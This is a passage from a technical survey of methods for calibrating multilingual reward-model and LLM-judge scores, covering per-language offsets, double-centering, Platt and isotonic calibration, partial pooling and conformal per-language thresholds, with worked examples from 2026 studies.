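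Converting a Hindi score to English and back with the conversion above returns the original score. Using ordinary regression to predict English scores from Hindi ones would be a mistake here because it pulls predictions towards the mean. With a correlation of 0.8 between the languages, the same round trip by regression would shrink a score's distance from the mean to 64 percent of the original.

The items must cover the kinds of prompts in the live traffic, because an offset can vary by prompt type. In the 23-language test by Zhou and colleagues, the gap between Skywork-LLaMA's average scores in Ukrainian and English was two and a half times as large on Chat-Hard as on Reasoning. Skywork-Gemma's average score was higher in English than in Ukrainian on Reasoning, but lower on Safety. The items should also include both good and bad responses, in case the scorer compresses one language's scale.

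A published method close to this one comes from a study of how chatbots explain their answers. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared explanations in seven languages by the similarity of their sentences, as measured by a multilingual text encoder. Raw similarity depends on the language pair, so the team anchored each pair at two points. The floor is the average similarity of unrelated sentences, and the ceiling is a high percentile of the similarity between sentences and their translations. The rescaled similarity is

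$$\frac{c-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

where $c$ is the raw similarity, and the team cuts off results below 0 or above 1. In an invented example, a raw similarity of 0.6 becomes 0.57 for a pair with a floor of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.9, but 0.44 for a pair with a floor of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.85. Two anchors can correct both an offset and a difference in spread. They do not guarantee that values between the anchors mean the same in every pair, as the paper acknowledges.

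A developer could build a similar floor for a preference scorer by pairing Hindi prompts with Hindi answers to other prompts. Nearly all such answers are bad, and producing them requires no translator or rater. This suggestion is untested, and the offset measured on irrelevant answers may differ from the offset on plausible answers near the cutoff.

### Calibrating rewards across languages

Reinforcement learning can need aligned scales even without a cutoff, because a language's score offset does not cancel when a group contains responses in several languages. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) introduces LRPO, a method that deliberately creates such groups. During training, it lets a chatbot answer a question in several languages, in case it knows more in one of them. The reward is the similarity between the response and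 a reference answer, again measured by a text encoder.

To calibrate this reward, the team had a language model translate 30 reference answers for each pair of languages and recorded the average similarity $\mu_{ij}$ between originals and translations. With $\mu$ as the average over all pairs, the calibrated reward is

$$s-\lambda(\mu_{ij}-\mu)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. This is the subtraction of a mean, with the mean taken from parallel items. An alternative version adds mismatched answers to the calibration data and replaces each similarity with its quantile among them.

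In one example, a Korean user asks how the code of two website themes differs. The reference and a Chinese response both mention responsive design, while a Korean response discusses something else. The Korean response has the higher raw similarity score (0.987 versus 0.971), apparently because it shares the reference's language. After calibration, the Chinese response scores higher (0.962 versus 0.955).

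The example also shows that rewards may be comparable across languages and still be poor at separating good answers from bad ones, which calibration cannot fix. In the quantile version, the Korean response gets 0.55. Mismatched answers make up about 92 percent of the calibration pairs, so if all pairs count equally, at least 40 percent of the mismatched answers resembled their reference more closely than this response did.

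For a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average over five benchmarks rose from 28.6 before training to 32.2 with mean calibration, the simpler method, and 31.9 with quantile calibration. Ordinary training in the language of each question reached 30.4. Guo and colleagues compare the two calibrations with the untrained model but not with training on raw similarity, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from calibration.

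### Removing the offsets in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues tested the subtraction of means on preference scores. For each reward model and category, they calculated

$$\hat b(\ell)=\mu_\ell-\mu_{\text{global}}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the average score of the rejected responses in language $\ell$ and $\mu_{\text{global}}$ is the overall average. They subtracted $\hat b(\ell)$ from every score in the language and applied the same median cutoff as before.

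| Category | Acceptance gap before (points) | Acceptance gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates fell by about two thirds. The paper reports 60.9 percent, apparently because it averages the percentage reductions for the 16 combinations of model and category. This is good evidence that a constant per language removes most of the gap at a median cutoff.

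After the subtraction, every language's average is $\mu_\ell-(\mu_\ell-\mu_{\text{global}})=\mu_{\text{global}}$, and this would be true even if the scores were random numbers. The paper also reports that the correction eliminated 100 percent of the variance between the languages' average scores and treats this as confirmation that one constant captures the differences, but the variance would disappear whether or not one constant does.

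The remaining 11.6 points are close to the 12 or so that chance alone would produce. The chance figure falls to about 10 if the offsets come from the same responses as the acceptance rates, because subtracting a sample's own mean also removes some of its random error. The paper describes no separate data for the correction, so 10 is probably the better comparison. In that case, the true remaining gap could be roughly 5 points on average.

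If a deployed system applied offsets estimated from 100 parallel items to new responses, estimation errors alone would spread the true acceptance rates of 23 languages over about 7 points, under the same assumptions as before. With 736 items, the number in M-RewardBench's Safety category, the spread would be about 2.5 points. The developer would also have to estimate offsets for each type of prompt and recognise the type in live traffic, because the test corrected each category separately.

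### What a constant leaves behind

Subtracting each language's mean score does not correct for differences in spread, and reward scores are more spread out in English than in Persian. This hardly matters at a cutoff near the mean. But if the scores were normally distributed, a stricter cutoff that passes 5 percent of the English responses would pass only 1.9 percent of the Persian ones. The correction would then make the filter stricter for Persian than for English, the reverse of the original problem.

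For any single cutoff, a developer can equalise acceptance rates on the parallel items by setting each language's threshold at the same quantile of that language's scores. This works even when the score distributions have different shapes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that shifting a threshold cannot equalise acceptance rates between such distributions, which holds if one shift has to work at every cutoff.

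Applying one conversion to all of a language's scores cannot remove differences that depend on the individual response. Some responses gain more than others from being in a particular language, and this language-by-item interaction accounts for 18.8 percent of the variance in the corrected scores. The rest is common to all languages. Suppose two responses have corrected scores of 2 and 0 in English but 1 and 1 in Hindi. Both languages average 1, so no offset remains, but a cutoff of 1.5 accepts the first response only in English.

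Differences in spread between languages contribute very little to this interaction. If the published standard deviations reflect only how much each language stretches a common scale, these differences account for about 0.3 percent of the variance. Standardising the scores would therefore leave nearly all of the interaction's 18.8 percent in place.

Users can get different decisions for the same content even after a correction equalizes acceptance rates across languages. The interaction between response and language raises some scores and lowers others, so its effect on acceptance rates averages out as the number of items grows, but it can still change the decision on a single response. For example, if scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 between two languages, and the cutoff in each language is the median, about 20 percent of responses are accepted in one language and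 rejected in the other.

### Double-centering with several judges

A developer who runs several judges on the same responses can compare the judges with one another. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, use these comparisons to correct each judge without labels. Let $a_{\ell b}$ be the average score that judge $b$ gives in language $\ell$, $a_\ell$ the average of all judges in that language, $a_b$ the judge's own average over all languages, and $a$ the overall average. The correction is

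$$(a_{\ell b}-a_\ell)-(a_b-a)$$

The first bracket is how much higher the judge scores than the average judge in that language, and the second is how much higher it scores than the average judge overall. Statisticians call this double-centering because it removes both the judge's average and the language's average. The remainder is the judge's leniency or strictness specific to that language, which the method subtracts from the judge's scores there.

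The table applies the formula to averages that Zhou and colleagues published for the rejected Chat-Hard responses in Hindi and English.

| Judge | Hindi, raw | English, raw | Gap | Hindi, corrected | English, corrected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 4.74 | 4.16 | 0.58 | 4.83 | 4.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.98 | 3.14 | 0.84 | 3.94 | 3.19 | 0.75 |
| M-Prometheus | 3.56 | 3.01 | 0.55 | 3.66 | 2.91 | 0.75 |
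| Llama 3.1 | 4.04 | 3.01 | 1.03 | 3.90 | 3.15 | 0.75 |
| Average | 4.08 | 3.33 | 0.75 | 4.08 | 3.33 | 0.75 |

Llama averages 3.525 over the two languages, the four judges average 4.08 in Hindi, and the overall average is 3.705. Llama's correction in Hindi is $(4.04-4.08)-(3.525-3.705)=0.14$, which lowers its Hindi average from 4.04 to 3.90. Before the correction, Llama scores higher than Qwen in Hindi and lower in English, but afterwards Qwen scores higher in both languages.

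Every judge still scores Hindi 0.75 higher than English. Double-centering cannot detect an offset that all judges share, as Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge. If all four judges added another 0.4 to their Hindi scores, both terms in the first bracket would rise by 0.4 and both terms in the second by 0.2, so the correction would stay the same. With a global cutoff, the largest part of the problem would remain in this example.

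The method is meant to make the ranking of judges the same in every language. In the paper's main experiment, six models judged the work of programming agents on 55 tasks, with prompts in eight languages. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges showed a rank reversal, meaning that each judge gave a higher average score than the other in at least one language. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's average was 36 points above GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points below it in Spanish. The paper describes a judge's overall level as skill, but all judges scored the same work, so a high average may only mean that a judge is lenient.

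Double-centering raised the average rank correlation between languages from 0.65 to 0.90 on tasks held out from the estimation. Standardising lowered it to 0.22 and quantile matching to −0.10, because both remove the differences between judges that the ranking depends on. This result doesn't count against using them to set cutoffs, where those differences are a nuisance. The estimates are fairly rough with 55 tasks, and by the paper's bound, only corrections larger than about 10 points clearly differ from zero.

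To compare the scores with human preferences, the team had five judges rate responses from M-RewardBench in seven languages. For each item in a sample of 100 per language, they averaged the judges' margins between the preferred and the rejected response. The sign of this average matched the human preference in 68.7 percent of cases before the correction and 76.6 percent after it, a gain of 7.9 points (95 percent interval 6.0 to 9.9).

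The published formula does not explain this gain. Subtracting the same correction from both responses' scores leaves a judge's margin unchanged. If the team instead corrected the margins, the average margin still should not change, because the five judges' corrections add up to zero in each language. Ties might explain the gain. Whole-number ratings often produce an average margin of exactly zero, which the team counted as a mismatch. Tiny rounding errors in the correction would turn such ties into verdicts, and about half of these would be right by chance. Ties in 16 percent of cases would be enough to produce the whole gain. Counting ties before and after the correction would test this guess.

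Unlike subtracting each language's mean in live traffic, double-centering keeps score differences between languages that all judges share. If Hindi responses really are better, all judges should score them higher, so that difference remains. Double-centering can therefore keep cutoffs consistent when a developer replaces one judge with another, even if base rates differ between languages. But if all judges score a language too high or too low, that offset also remains, and only parallel items or human labels can separate it from a real difference in quality.

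## Calibrating scores with labels in each language

With labelled Hindi responses, a developer can estimate the probability that a Hindi response with a given score is good, without assuming that Hindi and English responses are equally good on average. The developer then sets the cutoff at the score where this probability reaches the required minimum. For example, the minimum is 80 percent if a false accept is four times as bad as a false reject.

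### Three ways to convert a score

Platt scaling fits the logistic curve $p=1/(1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 s)})$ to the labelled responses. The best $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ minimise the average of $-\log p$ over good responses and $-\log(1-p)$ over bad ones. Solving the formula for the score gives the cutoff for a minimum probability $p^*$:

$$s^*=\frac{\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}-\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

In the running example, $\beta_1$ is 2 in both languages, and $\beta_0$ is 0 in A and −1.6 in B. For a probability of 0.8, the cutoff is therefore 0.69 in A and 1.49 in B. A response in B that scores 0.69, the cutoff for A, has a 45 percent chance of being good.

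With 100 random labels from language A, the estimated cutoff has a standard error of about 0.20, and with 400 labels about 0.10. A cutoff that is 0.20 too low accepts responses with a 73 percent chance of being good. So 100 labels are enough to find a large offset, but the standard that responses have to meet can still be considerably off.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter. It suits classifiers that assign a raw value to each possible answer, and divides all these values by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. For a filter with two answers, such as Shieldstral, the probability becomes

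$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{yes}-z_{no})/T}}$$

If the value for "yes" is one point higher than the value for "no", the probability of "yes" is 73 percent at $T=1$ and 62 percent at $T=2$. A higher temperature therefore corrects overconfidence. But equal values give 50 percent at every temperature, so temperature scaling cannot remove an offset. In language B, a score of 0 would stay at 50 percent, although the correct figure is 17 percent.

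Isotonic regression fits the labels with the step function that has the smallest squared error among those that never fall as the score rises. It assumes no particular curve. The usual algorithm sorts the responses by score, starts with 1 for each good response and 0 for each bad one, and averages neighbouring values wherever a higher one comes before a lower one. If the labels in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the algorithm averages the second and third, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

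The example also shows the risk of relying on few labels, since the top two responses get a probability of 100 percent from only two labels. Isotonic regression estimates the probability at the cutoff mostly from labels near it. In language A, about 12 of every 100 responses score within 0.25 of the cutoff, so 100 labels would include about 12 in that range. A share of 80 percent estimated from 12 labels has a standard error of 12 points. With 1,000 labels, about 120 would fall in that range, and the standard error would drop to about 4 points.

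| Method | Parameters per language | Labels needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $T$ | Fewest | Cannot remove an offset |
| Platt scaling | $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ | A few hundred | The true curve is not logistic |
| Isotonic regression | A step function | About 1,000 or more | Overfits, and gives many responses the same probability |

None of the three methods can represent a probability that falls as scores rise. Suppose good responses average +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad ones average −1 with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that a response is good then peaks at about 80 percent near a score of 1.7 and drops to 34 percent at a score of 4, but all three methods would still treat the highest scores as the safest. A developer should check the share of good responses among the top scores before relying on a fitted curve.

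When choosing which responses to label, a developer can include extra ones whose scores are near the expected cutoff, because selecting by score does not change the share of good responses at a given score. Collecting equal numbers of good and bad responses distorts that share, so the fitted probabilities are wrong for live traffic with a different base rate.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts responses into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction $c_b$ in each bin with the share of good responses $f_b$:

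$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|f_b-c_b|$$

$n_b$ is the number of responses in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total. If half the responses get a score of 0.9 and 80 percent of them are good, while the other half get 0.3 and 30 percent of them are good, the error is 5 percentage points.

Small samples inflate this error because it counts random deviations in either direction as positive. For a perfectly calibrated scorer whose predictions are spread evenly over ten bins, the expected error is about 10 points with 100 labels, 7 with 200 and 3 with 1,000. A language with 100 labels will therefore look worse calibrated than English with 5,000, even if the scorer is perfectly calibrated in both. Developers can use the same number of labels in each language, or simulate labels from the predicted probabilities many times to see how large an error chance alone produces.

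Calibration error calculated over all languages together can also understate the error within each language. At a score of 0.4, a response has a 69 percent chance of being good in language A and a 31 percent chance in language B. A single curve fitted to equal amounts of data from both gives 50 percent, which is correct for the mixture but wrong by 19 points in each language.

Even within one language, the average calibration error can be low when the error at the cutoff is large. If a tenth of the responses get a probability of 0.8 but only 60 percent of them are good, and all other predictions are well calibrated, the average error is 2 points. Measuring the share of good responses just above the cutoff is a more useful check.

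### Which probability the reward-model studies calibrated

Setting a cutoff requires the probability that a single response is acceptable. Many studies of reward models instead measure whether the model correctly predicts how often one response beats another. In language A, scores of 3.0 and 0.8 have the same gap as scores of −1.0 and −3.2, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-scoring response a 90 percent chance of winning in both pairs. But the response that scores 3.0 is almost certainly acceptable, while the one that scores −1.0 has a 12 percent chance of being acceptable.

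Three studies from 2026 each calibrated a different probability:

| Study | Probability tested | Result | Would a constant language offset affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD* | One response beats another | Error of 2.8 percent, against 8.8 for an older model | No |
| Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning* | A response is the best of four | Better-calibrated models tend to be more accurate | No |
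| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) | A response is bad, normal or good | Error of 26.7 percent before training, 5.2 after | Yes |

Peng and colleagues trained their reward model, WildReward, on about 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations, using the user's next message as a sign of satisfaction. To test calibration, they applied Platt scaling to the score gaps between paired responses, fitting on half the data and testing on the other half. The error was low, which is good evidence that the gaps indicate how reliable a ranking is.

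They also tested single responses, using 948 conversations in which the user had reacted positively or negatively. WildReward was better than conventional reward models at giving the positive cases higher scores. The paper describes this as strong global calibration, but they measured the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, which depends only on the order of the scores. This measure is also not very sensitive to offsets. In an equal mixture of languages A and B, it would be 90.5 percent with the offset and 92.1 percent without it.

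Thies and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four responses per prompt, and converted the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same constant to all four scores doesn't change these probabilities. The published formula leaves out the exponential function, presumably by mistake, since without it negative scores would give impossible probabilities. The link between calibration and accuracy was weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

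The same paper proves that correct probabilities for pairs do not even guarantee correct probabilities for longer rankings. Suppose all six orders of three responses are equally likely, but a model gives one order and its exact reverse a probability of one third each, and the other four one twelfth each. The model then correctly gives every pair a 50–50 split, even though its probability for each of the six orders is wrong, since each should be one sixth.

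Only *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tested something close to what setting a cutoff requires. For each response, its reward model, OPRM, assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 is bad, 4 to 6 is normal and 7 to 9 is good. Training on preference pairs alone reduced the calibration error from 26.7 to 10.6 percent. Adding labels for the three quality levels reduced it to 5.2 percent, which supports using absolute labels to set cutoffs.

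Much of this gain may come from higher accuracy rather than better-judged confidence. Accuracy, apparently at naming the quality level, rose from 69.6 to 90.9 percent. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was accuracy plus calibration error, or about 96 percent both before and after the full training. The calibration error could therefore grow again on harder responses, where accuracy is lower.

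None of the three studies reports calibration separately by language, and WildReward's training data were only in English and Chinese.

### Calibration outside English

The best evidence on other languages concerns a related question, whether language models' confidence in their answers matches how often those answers are correct. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model families on human-translated multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the option it chose.

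On the 15-language test, Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 4.6 percent in English and an average of 23.1 percent in the other languages. Seven of the eight models had a larger error outside English. The exception, Olmo 3, was poorly calibrated in English too. In two further tests, where Llama gave free-form answers, its average error across four confidence measures was about twice as high outside English.

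However, the figure of 23.1 percent is doubtful. With the standard formula, the calibration error cannot exceed the average distance between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In Chinese, Llama answered 23.1 percent of questions correctly, with an average confidence of 22.2 percent when it was right and 23.6 percent when it was wrong. The average distance is therefore $0.231\times 0.778+0.769\times 0.236$, or 36 percent. The published error is 41.9 percent, possibly because the calculation gave every bin the same weight regardless of how many answers it contained.

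Llama still did better in English on other measures in the paper that do not depend on bins. Its average confidence was 2.5 points below its accuracy in English and 6.7 points below it in other languages. More importantly, its confidence was 23.8 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in English, but only 6.3 points higher in other languages. If the same is true of preference scores, calibrated cutoffs will reject many good responses in the affected languages, as in language D.

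Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. A single temperature for all languages reduced the error of Aya, which is overconfident in every language, from 24.4 to 15.4 percent. It raised the error of Llama, which is well calibrated in English and underconfident in many other languages, from 22.4 to 23.4 percent. A single isotonic curve reduced the error to 9.2 percent for Aya and 20.2 percent for Llama.

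The lowest errors, 3.5 percent for Aya and 3.1 percent for Llama, came from a separate isotonic curve for each language. That method also used confidence from earlier layers of the network, chosen separately for each language. Choosing the layers alone reduced the errors to 11.4 and 6.0 percent, so the separate curves account for only the last 8 and 3 points or so of the reduction. The paper does not test separate curves on the ordinary final-layer confidence, which would be the closest comparison to calibrating a finished scorer.

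For Llama, the separate isotonic curves also lowered the chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than an incorrect one, from 72.9 to 69.1 percent, even with about 1,000 labels per language. An isotonic curve never reverses the order of two answers, but it can give them the same confidence, which probably caused the drop.

### Borrowing labels from other languages

A developer with 2,000 labels in English and 10 in Yoruba could fit a separate curve for Yoruba, which would be very imprecise, or use the English curve, which ignores the offset. Partial pooling is a compromise that combines a language's own estimate with the average of all languages, and gives the language's own estimate more weight when that language has more labels.

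Suppose that people rate responses on the same scale as the scorer, so that the average difference between score and rating estimates a language's offset. Let $\hat b_\ell$ be this estimate for language $\ell$, $\bar b$ the average offset over all languages, $\tau^2$ the variance of the true offsets between languages, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the differences within a language, and $n$ the number of labelled responses. The pooled estimate is

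$$w\,\hat b_\ell+(1-w)\,\bar b,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

With a between-language variance of 0.25 and a residual variance of 2, the weight on a language's own estimate is $0.25/(0.25+0.2)=0.56$ for 10 labels and $0.25/(0.25+0.02)=0.93$ for 100. If the offset estimated from the language's own labels is 0.9 and the average across languages is 0.4, the pooled estimate is 0.68 with 10 labels and 0.86 with 100.

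With 10 labels, pooling reduces the typical error from 0.45 to 0.33. With 100 labels, it makes almost no difference. The developer also has to estimate $\tau^2$, by subtracting the variance due to sampling from the variance of the per-language estimates. This works acceptably with 23 languages but poorly with three or four.

Partial pooling assumes that languages with few labels are no more likely than others to have large offsets. This is risky for preference scores, because scores in the 23-language test were higher in languages with less text on the web, which often have the fewest raters. If Yoruba's true offset is 1.2 and the average across languages is 0.4, the pooled estimate from 10 labels will average 0.84. On language A's scale, a cutoff based on that estimate would accept responses with a 66 percent chance of being good instead of 80 percent.

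Parallel items offer a better starting point than the average of all languages. If translated responses suggest an offset of 1.1 for Yoruba, the developer can pull the estimate towards 1.1. The human labels are then needed only to correct errors in that offset, such as those caused by poor translation.

The same approach works for Platt scaling. The simplest version estimates one slope $\beta_1$ from all languages and a separate intercept $\beta_0$ for each. In the running example, about 55 labels then locate the cutoff as precisely as 100 labels do when the developer estimates both the slope and the intercept. But the shared slope would be wrong for language C, where every score is twice as large and the correct slope is 1 instead of 2.

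### Overlapping groups

A scorer can be calibrated for Hindi overall but miscalibrated for some kinds of Hindi text. Suppose that 80 percent of the Hindi responses scored as having a 0.8 probability of being good are in fact good. If a fifth of these responses are about medicine, the share that are good could be 60 percent for the medical responses and 85 percent for the rest.

Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right, within a small tolerance, for every group on a list and at every predicted level. The groups can overlap, so a single response can count as Hindi, as medical and as written in a particular dialect. A common algorithm repeats three steps:

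1. For each group and each range of predicted probabilities, calculate the average difference between the labels and the predictions.
2. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, add it to every prediction in that group and range. The medical responses in the example would go from 0.8 to 0.6.
3. Check all the groups again, because a correction for one group also changes the predictions for any group that overlaps with it.

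If a group and range contain a share $m$ of all responses and the average difference is $\Delta$, the correction lowers the mean squared error by $m\Delta^2$. The error cannot fall below zero, so the process always ends after a limited number of corrections above the tolerance.

Overlapping groups use labels efficiently because each label counts towards several groups. If 10,000 labels are spread evenly over 23 languages and 10 topics, each language has about 435 and each topic has 1,000, but each combination of language and topic has only about 43. But the guarantee covers only the groups on the list. If the list includes Hindi and medicine but not Hindi medical responses, errors on Hindi medical responses can cancel against errors on medical responses in other languages and go unnoticed. Adding all 230 combinations would leave too few labels for each, and the algorithm would start to correct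 random noise. Checking the result on separate labels would reveal this.

Using the corrected scorer on live traffic also requires identifying the group each input belongs to. This is usually easy when the groups are languages, but harder when they are dialects or topics.

### When raters differ between languages

All of these methods copy differences in raters' strictness into the cutoffs. Strict Hindi raters raise the Hindi cutoff, just as an upward offset in the Hindi scores would.

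Shared anchor items can help separate the two causes. These are parallel items that raters in every language score along with their normal work. Suppose the anchors average 3.9 out of 5 from English raters and 3.4 from Hindi raters. The difference of 0.5 could mean Hindi raters are stricter or the translations are worse. Bilingual raters can distinguish these explanations, because the same people rate both versions. If they give the English versions 3.8 and the Hindi ones 3.7, translation explains 0.1 of the difference and strictness the other 0.4. The developer can then add 0.4 to the Hindi ratings before deciding which responses count as good.

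Bilingual raters should not see both versions of the same item, because they may repeat their first rating. They may also be unrepresentative of people who speak only one of the languages. A Hindi speaker with fluent English might expect different things from a chatbot than someone who speaks only Hindi, or might judge errors less confidently in their second language.

The number of raters matters as much as the number of items. If individual raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference in average strictness between two groups of five raters has a standard error of 0.25, however many items they rate. With 20 raters in each group, the standard error is 0.13.

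Normalising each rater's ratings, as COMET does, removes differences in strictness between raters. But if each rater works in only one language, it also removes any real difference in quality between languages, as subtracting each language's mean score does.

Users' reactions are cheaper than ratings but have their own biases. Peng and colleagues analysed a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 17 percent were negative about the previous response, only 1 percent were positive, and the rest expressed no clear view. Users also complained when the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. The team used a language model to find and correct 572 such cases, about 0.3 percent of the final dataset. Without this step, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. If speakers of one language complain more readily than others, the labels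 would contain a similar bias, and a developer could mistake it for lower-quality responses in that language.

Using an LLM judge as the rater would be cheaper still, but the judge may have its own language offset, and calibrating against it would transfer that offset to the cutoffs.

Raters in different languages can disagree without either being wrong. Hindi speakers may expect a more formal tone, so an accurate Hindi translation of an acceptable English response can still be rude. The developer should probably keep the local raters' standard for tone, but the standard for factual errors should be the same in every language. Separate labels for tone and factual errors make it possible to do both.

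## Setting per-language thresholds with error guarantees

A calibration curve gives the right cutoff only if it fits the data, which is hard to check with 100 Hindi labels. Split conformal prediction instead takes the cutoff directly from the sorted scores of labelled responses, and it limits the average error rate whatever the shape of the score distribution.

### How split conformal prediction works

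The method needs $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training the scorer, called calibration data, and a number for each that measures how unusual it is. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate $\alpha$, sorts the numbers from lowest to highest, and takes the one at rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The number for a new example is then at or below this cutoff with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

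The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning every order of the $n$ calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same traffic meet this condition. The new example is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the lowest $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$. With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 90 and the probability is exactly 90 percent. If there are no ties, the probability is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, as Zerva and Martins explain in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023), so with a large sample it is at most slightly above the target of $1-\alpha$.

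To limit the false-accept rate, the developer calibrates on bad responses only. The preference score can measure how unusual each response is, because high scores are unusual for bad responses. Only responses that score above the cutoff pass. With 99 bad responses and a limit of 5 percent, the cutoff is the 95th-lowest score, so a new bad response passes only if it ranks in the top five of the 100 bad responses, counting itself. The calculation doesn't use good responses, so the limit holds at any base rate, but the method doesn't guarantee how many good responses pass.

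A limit of 5 percent requires at least 19 bad responses, and a limit of 1 percent requires at least 99. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and no score in the sample is high enough to be the cutoff. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which filters claims in generated answers, sets the cutoff to infinity in this case, so no claim passes.

Whole-number ratings cause a similar problem. If a judge gives the top rating of 5 to 8 percent of bad Hindi responses, the cutoff for a 5 percent limit is 5, and no response can score above it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) breaks such ties by adding a small random number to each score, but some decisions then depend on chance. *ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrates classifiers on legitimate examples so that they wrongly flag at most 1 percent of such examples. With GPT-4o's coarse scores, the classifier caught only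 56 percent of the cases it should have flagged. Random tie-breaking raised this to 80 percent, but 17 percent of all decisions then depended on the random number.

### One cutoff or one per language

If the calibration data combine several languages, the limit holds for a bad response drawn at random from the mixture, but not necessarily within each language. The table applies a 5 percent limit to languages A and B from the earlier example, with equal numbers of bad responses from each and enough data to ignore sampling error.

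| Calibration | Cutoff in A and B | False-accept rate in A | False-accept rate in B | Good responses that pass in A | Good responses that pass in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.17 and 1.17 | 1.5% | 8.5% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Separate | 0.64 and 1.44 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 63.9% | 63.9% |

The pooled result also depends on the mix of languages. If nine tenths of the bad responses were in A, the pooled cutoff would fall to 0.78 and the false-accept rate in B would rise to 16 percent, while the overall rate stayed at 5 percent.

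Calibrating each language separately, like quantile matching, corrects any distortion that preserves the order of that language's scores. It does not improve the ranking, and *ConformalGuard* notes that this is true of conformal cutoffs in general. In the noisier language D, a 5 percent limit lets through only 40.9 percent of good responses, compared with 63.9 percent in A.

### Errors among which responses?

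A guarantee of "at most 5 percent errors" can mean 5 percent of all inputs, of bad responses or of accepted responses. The table shows all three rates for language A at the cutoff of 0.64.

| Base rate of good responses | Share of bad responses that pass | Share of all inputs that are bad and pass | Share of accepted responses that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
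| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 41.3% |

Which of these to limit depends on the use. A limit on errors among all inputs is the weakest of the three, because a system can meet it by accepting very little. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which filters machine translations of English instructions into formal logic, points out that even a system with a useless score can meet such a limit by accepting a random subset. If half of all responses are bad and the limit is 5 percent, the system can accept 10 percent of responses at random. Half of those are bad, but that is only 5 percent of all inputs.

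### A test in African languages

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of pooled and per-language calibration. It uses two collections of African-language text. One has news articles on seven topics in 16 languages, including English. The other has tweets with positive, neutral or negative sentiment in 14 languages, two of which (Oromo and Tigrinya) were not in the classifier's training data. For each collection, Vangala and Vangala trained one simple classifier on counts of words and character sequences, which took less than four minutes on a single processor core.

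The classifier gives each possible label a probability. In calibration, an example's unusualness is 1 minus the probability of its true label. For a new text, the system lists every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$, where $\hat q$ is the cutoff from calibration. If the list contains exactly one label, the system assigns it automatically. Otherwise, it defers to a person. The target was 90 percent coverage, meaning that the list contains the true label 90 percent of the time. An automatic label is wrong only if the list misses the true label, so at most 10 percent of all inputs should get a wrong automatic label.

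With pooled calibration, coverage over all languages was 90.2 percent for news and 90.1 percent for tweets. But in the news data it was only 77.5 percent in Somali, 83.7 percent in Tigrinya and 86.8 percent in Swahili, compared with 96.4 percent in Nigerian Pidgin. In the tweets, coverage was more than two points below the target for seven of the 12 languages seen in training. With a separate threshold for each language, coverage was between 89.1 and 91.0 percent for every news language, and between 90.0 and 91.0 percent for every tweet language seen in training.

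This required more human review in the difficult languages. The system sent 42.9 percent of Somali articles to a person, up from 9.5 percent. For tweets, it deferred about 85 percent in Amharic and Xitsonga but 35 percent in Igbo. Across all languages, the share deferred rose from 6.6 to 10.1 percent for news and fell from 59.4 to 58.4 percent for tweets.

The last column below is calculated from the published rates and shows how the system did on its actual promise about wrong automatic labels.

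| Language and threshold | Coverage | Sent to a person | Automatic labels that are correct | Share of all inputs with a wrong automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali news, pooled | 77.5% | 9.5% | 79.5% | 18.6% |
| Somali news, separate | about 90% | 42.9% | 94.4% | 3.2% |
| Oromo tweets, pooled | 77.5% | 90.7% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
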